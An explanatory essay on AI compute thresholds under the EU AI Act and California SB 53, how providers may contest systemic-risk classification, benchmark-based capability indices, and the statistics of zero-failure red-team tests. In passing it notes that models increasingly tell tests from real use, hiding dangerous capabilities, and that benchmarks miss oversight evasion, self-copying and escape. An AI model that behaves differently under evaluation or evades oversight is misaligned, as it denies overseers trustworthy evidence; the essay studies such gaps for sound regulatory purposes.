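# Proving a negative: evidence that AI models above a compute threshold pose no elevated risk

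## What compute thresholds presume, and what an exemption would have to show

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, spent on training an AI model, above which a law applies extra duties to that model. The European Union and California both have one. Legislators use computation as a proxy for how capable a model is likely to be, and capability as a proxy for how much damage the model could do or help someone do. These proxies are sometimes wrong, so a model above the threshold may be no more dangerous than the models below it. Its developer then has a reason to ask for an exemption or a higher threshold. Either request requires the developer to prove that a risk is absent.

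### Counting operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

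A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For large language models of the most common design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (word fragments). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so this model could fall on either side of 10^25.

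Much of the appeal of compute thresholds is that compute can be known early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify compute without seeing a developer's secrets, and that a developer who uses less compute will usually get a worse model.

Compute is connected with danger more loosely, through scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's loss (roughly, its average prediction error) falls as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance with more potential for harm. None of these three links is tight, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and defend the threshold only as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier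 AI* (2024) takes much the same view, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no agreement among researchers on whether such thresholds are desirable. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the AI Act's articles, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one that should change over time.

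### What crossing the line triggers

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The model is then classified as having "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to such capabilities. *Article 55* requires the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, to evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission.

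*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer above it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. A general-purpose model above 10^26 is a "frontier model" whatever its capabilities, so there is no presumption for a developer to rebut. An exemption would require changing the definition, which a state department must review every year.

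The models above these thresholds are a mixed group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, listed 33 that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more as of about mid-2025. Their estimated compute ranges from 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 to 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, and they probably include three video generators. GPT-4 is listed at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which was at the frontier when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 but is far from it now. The list is weak evidence on how well compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI inferred many of the compute figures from benchmark scores.

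### Two ways for a line to be wrong

A threshold is over-inclusive if it catches models that don't pose the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive if it misses models that do. To see how these errors trade off, suppose that ten models, numbered in order of training compute, all lie above the current threshold, but only models 4, 9 and 10 could materially help someone cause a disaster.

| Position of the line | Models caught | Harmless models caught | Risky models missed |
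|---|---|---|---|
| Below model 1 (present line) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Between models 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Between models 4 and 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Between models 8 and 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

No threshold brings both errors to zero, because model 4 is more dangerous than its compute suggests. Moving the threshold to just below model 4 would not increase either error, but a regulator would already have to know which models are risky to put it there.

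If the duties cost $2 million per model per year, the present line wastes $14 million a year on harmless models. Moving it up to between models 8 and 9 would save $16 million a year in total but leave model 4 unsupervised. If that model has a 1 in 50 chance each year of contributing to a billion-dollar disaster that the duties would have prevented, the expected loss is $20 million a year and the move is a mistake. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million and the move is worthwhile. The right choice therefore depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well. Developers also see the compliance bill every year, while the people who would be harmed by a missed model may learn of it only afterwards.

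*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that a government's demands on a company should be proportionate to the risk. A threshold that covers harmless models violates that principle, but it has to cover some of them to catch the dangerous ones, and the violation is small if the only consequence is closer scrutiny. Seeking an exemption in Europe is awkward because the best evidence that a model is harmless comes from careful evaluation, which is one of the duties the exemption would lift.

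Models below a compute threshold can be risky too. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that gains increasingly come from such techniques, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The European and Californian compute totals include fine-tuning, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer its users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses initial training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

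### One model, or every model in a range

A threshold is over-inclusive in the literal sense if even one model above it is harmless. This is hardly controversial, and even the European Commission accepts that such models may exist. The disputes are about two stronger claims, which need different evidence.

The claim "This model poses no elevated risk" is about one finished model. Evaluators can test the model, and its developer can describe its size, its training data and the tools it will have. New tools or further training may later overturn a finding of no elevated risk, but at any given time evaluators have a specific version to examine.

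The claim "Models in this compute range pose no elevated risk" also covers models that nobody has tested or even built. In the invented case, clean results for models 1, 2 and 3 could tempt regulators to exempt everything up to model 5, including model 4. As training methods improve, the same compute also buys more capability, so a range that is harmless this year may not be harmless in two years. Heim and Koessler accept that regulators should raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to pose limited risk, and they list better training methods as a reason to lower it. A case for raising the threshold would therefore need results from many models, above all those that are unusually capable for their compute, and some reason to expect that later models will resemble those tested.

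### Elevated compared with what?

A claim of "no elevated risk" needs a baseline to compare the model's risk with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) framed the question as one of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what existing technologies or other models already create. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) endorses this approach for models whose parameters anyone can download, but notes that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

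The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to raise risk. Suppose 10% of novices complete a difficult step in a harmful project with the internet alone, 28% with models already on the market, and 29% with a new model. The new model nearly triples the success rate relative to the internet alone, but adds only one percentage point relative to existing models, a difference few studies could detect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying only on the comparison with other models, because each release then becomes the baseline for the next. Ten successive releases that each added two percentage points would all look harmless, even though they would raise the success rate by twenty points in total.

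The two laws in effect use different baselines. The European definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model well behind them falls outside it no matter how far it exceeds a search engine. California excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer cannot rely on that exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers. For some harms, no baseline exists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk first without language models and then with them, but notes that the first step does not apply to a model escaping human control.

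What an exemption would have to show also depends on which harms the law covers. California's definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few routes such as weapons of mass destruction or unsupervised cyberattacks. The European definition extends to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model that is no help to someone planning a poisoning may still be good at breaking into computers, so finding no risk in one area has no bearing on the other.

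The risk a model adds also depends on who uses it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post for the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an actor's existing resources to a ladder with some rungs missing. A novice may lack so many rungs that the model's help changes nothing, while a trained group with a laboratory may lack only the one the model supplies. A study of novices therefore does not show whether the model would help a trained group.

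The last question is whether safeguards can justify an exemption when a model is able to give dangerous help but refuses to. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out of the systemic-risk class, because in its view the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. That seems right at least for downloadable models, since others can remove the safeguards with further training.

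A checkable claim, much narrower than "this model is safe", might read: "With its safeguards removed, this model gives people without scientific training no material help towards a mass-casualty biological attack beyond what they can find on the internet."

### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is a dangerous-capability evaluation in which the model fails tasks that bear on serious harm, such as answering expert biology questions or breaking into a simulated computer network. These tasks are usually safer or simpler proxies for the real ones, and the result depends on how hard the evaluators worked to bring out the model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

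An uplift study compares how well people perform when one group has access to the model and another has only the baseline. If the groups do equally well, that is direct evidence about whether the model helps anyone. But such studies are slow and expensive, and a small one can miss a real effect. The findings also apply only to the kind of participant and the version of the model studied.

An inability argument is a type of safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It rests on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm. The developer lists the ways the harm could happen and uses test results to argue that each would require the model to do something it cannot do. This makes the assumptions visible, which a test score alone does not, but the argument fails if the developer misses even one way the harm could happen.

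All three can end in a null result, which may mean very little. Suppose one of the ten invented models is picked at random, so that the chance of its being risky is 30%. Test A detects nine out of ten risky models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is risky drops to about 4%. Test B detects only two out of ten, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 26%. The evaluators would report "we found no dangerous capability" in both cases, but only the pass on test A is strong evidence that the model is harmless, because a risky model would very probably have failed. A developer who relies on a null result therefore has to show that the test would have caught the danger if it were there. The number of clean trials needed to show this can be calculated.

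### Who loses when nobody knows

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the European presumption, the Commission places the burden on the provider, so doubt keeps the model in the regulated class, whereas doubt in a criminal trial frees the accused. A practical argument for this is that the developer has the model, the training records and usually the larger budget. Some may object that a provider held to certainty could never succeed, because no amount of testing can exclude every danger. This objection applies to the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence is enough, and a regulator can set a reachable standard while leaving the burden on the provider. The burden is less formal for the threshold itself, but doubt has a similar effect, because the threshold stays where it is until the Commission or California's legislature has a reason to move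 it.

Inconclusive evidence is not rare. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out this danger does not prove it, so a model with such results would avoid extra duties if a regulator had to prove the danger, but would remain subject to them if the developer had to disprove it.

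## How a provider can contest a systemic-risk classification in the European Union

If doubt remains, a European provider keeps the extra duties, but the AI Act gives it a procedure for arguing its case. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", even though it exceeds the compute threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe how it will handle such arguments and also contain its formula for estimating compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

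Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The procedure below applies to models classified because of the presumption.

### Notifying the Commission, perhaps before the model exists

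A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that the model will pass it. Because developers allocate their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has to notify then, before the model exists. If it doesn't, the provider has to keep counting throughout the model's life, because later training adds to the total. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

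The notification contains the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to calculate it. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines.

Under Article 52 the provider presents its arguments "with its notification", so it may have to argue about a model that it hasn't trained yet. The European Commission has since relaxed this in published answers to providers' questions. The Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, allow for uncertainty in its decision, and set conditions for reviewing the case.

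### The evidence

The European Commission wants to know what the model can do, or what the provider expects it to do, including results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts. One method is a scaling analysis, in which the provider trains several small models, tests them and extrapolates from the results. For example, if models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 31%, 42% and 53% on a benchmark, each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 percentage points, so the forecast is 64% at 10^25 FLOP and about 68% at 2.3 × 10^25. If the most advanced models score 90%, the forecast gives the provider some evidence that its model is less capable than they are.

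A forecast based on smaller models' scores is only a starting point, because those models may have had different training data or post-training, and scores don't always rise in a straight line. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, note that predicting a model's capability from scaling laws "is still elusive". A finished model's test results are better evidence than any forecast, so the Commission's willingness to consider later submissions is important.

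The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability, including the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples, the selection and processing of the data, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will probably use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once). The Commission can use these details to judge whether a low forecast is believable. For example, a forecast for the model alone would be misleading if the provider planned to connect it to a web browser and a programming environment.

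### What the provider has to prove

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can then respond and consult the file, except for confidential material. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments, but Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision.

The provider bears the burden of proof, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous or even advanced. Article 52 requires the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. For a provider that disputes its model's high-impact capabilities, the Commission words the test differently, requiring arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption".

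That wording is less demanding than the Act's in one respect, because a provider has only to call the presumption into question, not demonstrate that it is false. The provider therefore need not prove with certainty that its model lags behind. But the wording is also stricter, because "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52, means that the doubt has to be obvious. A model that trails the leaders by two points on one benchmark and beats them on another would probably fail this test, while a model that trails by twenty points on every benchmark would probably pass. The Commission has given no figure, so a provider can only guess about cases in between. The provider could also argue before the Court of Justice that the Commission has made the test stricter than the Act allows.

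Besides benchmark scores, the Commission considers compute again, looking at how far the model exceeds the threshold and how well compute indicates that the model is among the most advanced. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an easier case than one at 2 × 10^26 with the same scores. This is reasonable when the scores are forecasts, but it makes less sense for a finished model, because a model can be mediocre even if its developer used a great deal of compute.

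### Duties in the meantime, and exemptions that can end

Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 June and the Commission decides on 1 October. The duties apply from 1 June. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but by then the provider has had to comply for four months and may have paid for much of the evaluation it hoped to avoid.

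The exemption is worth more to providers that release a model without charge under a free and open-source licence. These providers can skip several documentation duties and need not appoint a representative in the EU, but the European Commission points out that these concessions do not apply to models with systemic risk. An open-source provider that successfully contests the classification therefore also regains them.

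A provider that wins an exemption must notify the European Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, or if the original information turns out to be substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then withdraw the exemption. It treats every version that a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, so selling an upgrade under a new name would not avoid these rules. The Commission explained in an earlier set of answers that it can also later designate an exempted model as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of users and access to tools.

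Changes by other companies are harder to track. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant, which roughly means that it used more than a third of the original training compute. If a downloadable model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP wins an exemption, then by that test another company could add almost 10^25 FLOP of further training without becoming a provider, and the exempted provider might never hear of it.

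The rules for reconsideration are also uneven. If the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, giving new reasons, six months after the designation and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 grants no such right to a provider whose arguments failed after a notification. That provider has to rely on any conditions for reassessment that the Commission wrote into the rejection. Reassessment matters because a model that is among the most advanced one year may be far behind the next.

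### Behind the frontier is not the same as harmless

A provider's main argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these by comparison with the leading models, so the provider has to show that other models are clearly more capable, not that its own model is safe. The European Commission treats a model without high-impact capabilities as posing no systemic risk, whatever harm it could do.

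The Commission has said that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level, and that it expects the level to move as models improve. Suppose a model can guide a novice through much of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and five newer models can do it more reliably. The provider could win an exemption because its model's benchmark scores are well below theirs. If it had applied two years earlier, when no other model was as good, it would have lost, even though the model would have been just as helpful to the novice.

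One argument for this approach is that new dangers are likely to appear first in the strongest models, so a regulator with limited staff learns most by watching those. Another is that a sixth model adds less risk when five better ones are already available. The second argument is weaker if the five better models sit behind their developers' safeguards and anyone can download the sixth, because the exemption then goes to the model a malicious user would choose.

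The timing of the comparison disadvantages providers that notify before training. The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so these providers must compare their model's forecast capabilities with those of the leading models at that time. When their own model comes out months later, the leading models will probably be better. Some models that will be unremarkable on release may therefore count as among the most advanced when their providers notify the Commission.

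Under Article 52, a model above the threshold lacks systemic risk only "exceptionally", which may no longer be accurate. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the legal news service Out-Law in 2025 that large numbers of models had probably exceeded the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it in the coming months. They can't all be among the most advanced, so if the Commission applied its own definition consistently, it might have to exempt a large share of the models above the threshold one at a time. This is one reason some governments and experts want to change the threshold instead.

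### Advanced but without systemic risk

A provider may also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that, for some other reason, it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission mentions this possibility in its answers on the guidelines, but gives no example of such a model.

A provider cannot successfully contest the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the European Commission does not count safeguards, whether existing or planned. In its later answers, the Commission calls the risk that remains after good safeguards "(acceptable) systemic risk". A model can be exempted only if it would pose no systemic risk with all its safety and security measures removed.

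So the reason has to lie in the model itself, and it is hard to think of one that would work. A model too narrow to do much harm probably needs no exemption. In its guidelines, for example, the Commission does not count models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather as general-purpose models, however much compute went into them. Having few users addresses only the risks that come from a model's reach, and the Act's definition also covers risks that come from its foreseeable negative effects.

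A provider has a more promising case if the model's developer removed dangerous material, such as advanced virology, from the training data. The guidelines do not settle whether this is a mitigation, which doesn't count, or a characteristic of the model, which does. The Commission lists data selection as useful evidence about capability, which favours the provider. A sensible test would be how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge, by further training or by giving the model access to a library.

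Even then the provider would have dealt with only one kind of harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a European Commission press release, also lists cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control over AI, chemical and nuclear incidents, and threats to fundamental rights. A model that writes, programs and reasons as well as the leading models is almost certainly relevant to at least one of these. The provider of a video generator has a better chance, since the model cannot break into a computer network, but convincing fake footage is an obvious means of manipulation. Without safeguards to point to, a provider has almost no argument left under this heading.

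### Putting a number on "most advanced"

Most providers will therefore have to show that their model is behind the frontier, which requires deciding how to measure the distance. The Act empowers the Commission to adopt benchmarks for this purpose. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), assembled a group of outside experts to work on such questions. That work led to the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which does not represent the Commission's position.

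The proposal is to test each model on a basket of benchmarks, combine the results into one score, and compare that score with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. The suggested basket has six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
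- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which the model works as a coding agent
- a subset of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering

The worked example uses only the first four, with results for 33 models.

The weights come from principal component analysis, a method for replacing several measurements with fewer while losing as little information as possible. Each model is treated as a point with four coordinates, one for each benchmark, after rescaling the benchmarks so that the scores on each are equally spread out. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the 33 points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's score is its position along that direction, with zero for the average model. In the example, this score captures 69% of the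 variation among the models. It leaves out the rest, such as whether a model is unusually good at programming for its general level.

Let M, G, L and H stand for a model's results, written as fractions, on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval. With rounded weights, the formula is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

The reference model in the example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. Its score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Any model at or above 0.99 would have high-impact capabilities. Some of the results are:

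| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

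Meta could use the measure to argue that the presumption is wrong for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, but it scores well below GPT-4o. Mistral Large is also below the reference, but only by 0.05, and 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. It would be hard to argue that such a small difference "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

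The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, 9 of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities. With o1-preview, which came second in the ranking, only 2 do. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic for July 2025. They leave the decision to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. The weights hardly matter, because the four benchmarks contribute almost equally. The study offers a plain average as a simpler alternative, which gives GPT-4o 63.8%, Mistral Large 63.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3% and leaves their order unchanged.

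To save money, the study proposes testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is deemed not to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider can stop there. The second stage uses GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests, including the expensive ones in which the model works as an agent. Of the 33 models in the example, 19 would stop at the first stage, and none of them scored as high as GPT-4o overall. The cut-offs are only illustrative, and the study does not make clear whether falling below one of the two second-stage cut-offs is enough to end testing. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is below the cut-off on GPQA-diamond but just above it on MATH level 5.

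### How far the measure can be trusted

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking changes when the data change. When they added random errors, typically of 2.5 percentage points, to the benchmark results, the order changed for only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models. Dropping any one benchmark also left the ranking mostly intact. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

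This is convincing for the ranking as a whole but less so for a model near the reference score. Errors of that size on each of the four tests, if independent, would move a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The study describes such errors as large, and averaging several runs would reduce them. Still, a regulator using this measure would need a margin below the reference score, and the study does not propose one.

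DeepSeek-R1's result is a more serious warning. The model came third from last, below much smaller models, because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their test of this model was broken and that their work is a proof of concept with many known failures. But in a real procedure, its score of −2.66 would look like excellent grounds for an exemption. The error was easy to spot here because R1 was already known to be a strong model. With a new model that nobody else has tried, the Commission would have to find the mistake itself, since a provider that wants an exemption has little reason to look for it.

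The benchmarks also go out of date. The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and recommends revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. On that schedule, a regulator would have made at least two revisions by December 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval no longer distinguished between the leading models and that MMLU-Pro soon wouldn't. The leading models have since far surpassed GPT-4o, so the published example is useful only as an illustration of the method.

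An outdated basket of tests hurts providers whose models are behind the leading ones. A perfect result on all four tests gives the maximum score of 4.90. Suppose the leaders get 97% on every test and a much weaker model gets 95%. Their scores differ by only 0.20, so the weaker model looks like one of the most advanced, and its provider would need harder tests to show the difference. But if the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference, nearly every new large model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

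Newer and harder tests of the same kind would still measure general ability rather than danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly write that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities, and they leave open whether their measure is suitable for deciding which models have systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) looked for gaps in widely used benchmarks by using a language model to sort nearly 195,000 test questions according to the capabilities and tendencies relevant to the EU's rules. Many of the questions dealt with tendencies such as hallucination, which means presenting invented information as fact. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The language model will have sorted some questions wrongly, but it is unlikely to have overlooked whole subjects. Results on such benchmarks can help to compare a model with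 its rivals, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could escape human control.

### No exemption on the public record

Nobody outside the European Commission can yet see how strictly it applies these rules. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would also reveal most exemptions, because readers would notice if a well-known model above the threshold was missing. In October 2026 the Commission's page on Article 52 did not link to any list.

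Neither the Commission's other pages on the subject nor the July 2026 press release on the start of enforcement mentions a provider that has asked for or received an exemption. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules, has received information from providers since August 2025 and discussed compliance with them, but it gives no numbers. The AI Office evidently has its own view of which models are in the class. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk.

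There is no public evidence that any provider has used the procedure. Some may have, since providers file their arguments confidentially and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions. It would not be surprising if few had tried. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the companies concerned have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and already do much of what the duties require. Contesting the classification would also require a company to argue that its model is clearly not one of the best in the world, even if it advertises otherwise.

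## What zero failures in a test can show

Benchmark scores can show that a model is behind its rivals, but a developer who wants to show that it is harmless needs tests of dangerous behaviour in which nothing went wrong. Suppose evaluators send a model all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set designed to draw out harmful answers, and it never gives one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, calculates how much such a result can show. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check most of it with a calculator.

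### The highest rate a clean test leaves open

In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a rule of thumb. If none of n patients has had a complication, doctors can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied this "rule of three" to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

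The rule assumes that each trial independently has the same probability p of producing harm. The chance of no harm in n trials is then (1 − p)^n, and the upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact limit is 0.57%, about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Some papers, including *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), use a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the calculation and raises the limit to 0.71%. A failure rate at either limit would mean thousands of harmful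 answers in a million similar requests.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk, while the observed rate is zero. Neither number helps much in choosing between the agents. The limit fell to 0.11% when the analysis started from the assumption that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one. Prior knowledge can therefore matter more than the test. But radiologists had long experience with the old agent, and nobody has a comparable record of how often AI models contribute to disasters.

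### The same result as strong evidence and as almost none

A regulator has to judge whether a model's risk is elevated or acceptable. Let p1 be the harm rate (the share of trials that produce harmful output) if the risk is elevated, and p0 the rate if it is acceptable. For n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is:

Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

This is the chance that a risky model passes without a failure, divided by the chance that an acceptable one does. Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur sets p0 at half of p1, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm. For 520 prompts the results are:

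| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Harm rate if risk is acceptable | Chance a risky model passes | Chance an acceptable model passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.073 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being risky before the test, as in the earlier example of ten models. If risky models fail once in 100 prompts, a test with no failures cuts that chance to 3%, because a risky model should have produced about five harmful answers. If they fail once in 1,000 prompts, the chance falls only to 25%, because risky models would average about 0.5 harmful answers and most would pass.

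Strong evidence of this kind is also hard to get. At the higher rate, an acceptable model has only a 7.4% chance of passing, so a regulator who required zero failures would reject about 93% of acceptable models.

The result at 1 in 1,000 would be weak even if the acceptable model never produced harm, instead of being half as bad as the risky one. The ratio would still be 0.59, which would lower the 30% chance only to about 20%.

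### How many prompts would be enough

A regulator can turn the formula round and ask how many clean trials it needs. If τ is the likelihood ratio it requires, then:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as costly as needlessly delaying a harmless one, and the odds are even before the test, the regulator needs a ratio of 0.01. With p0 again at half of p1, these are the numbers of clean trials required:

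| Harm rate if risk is elevated | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

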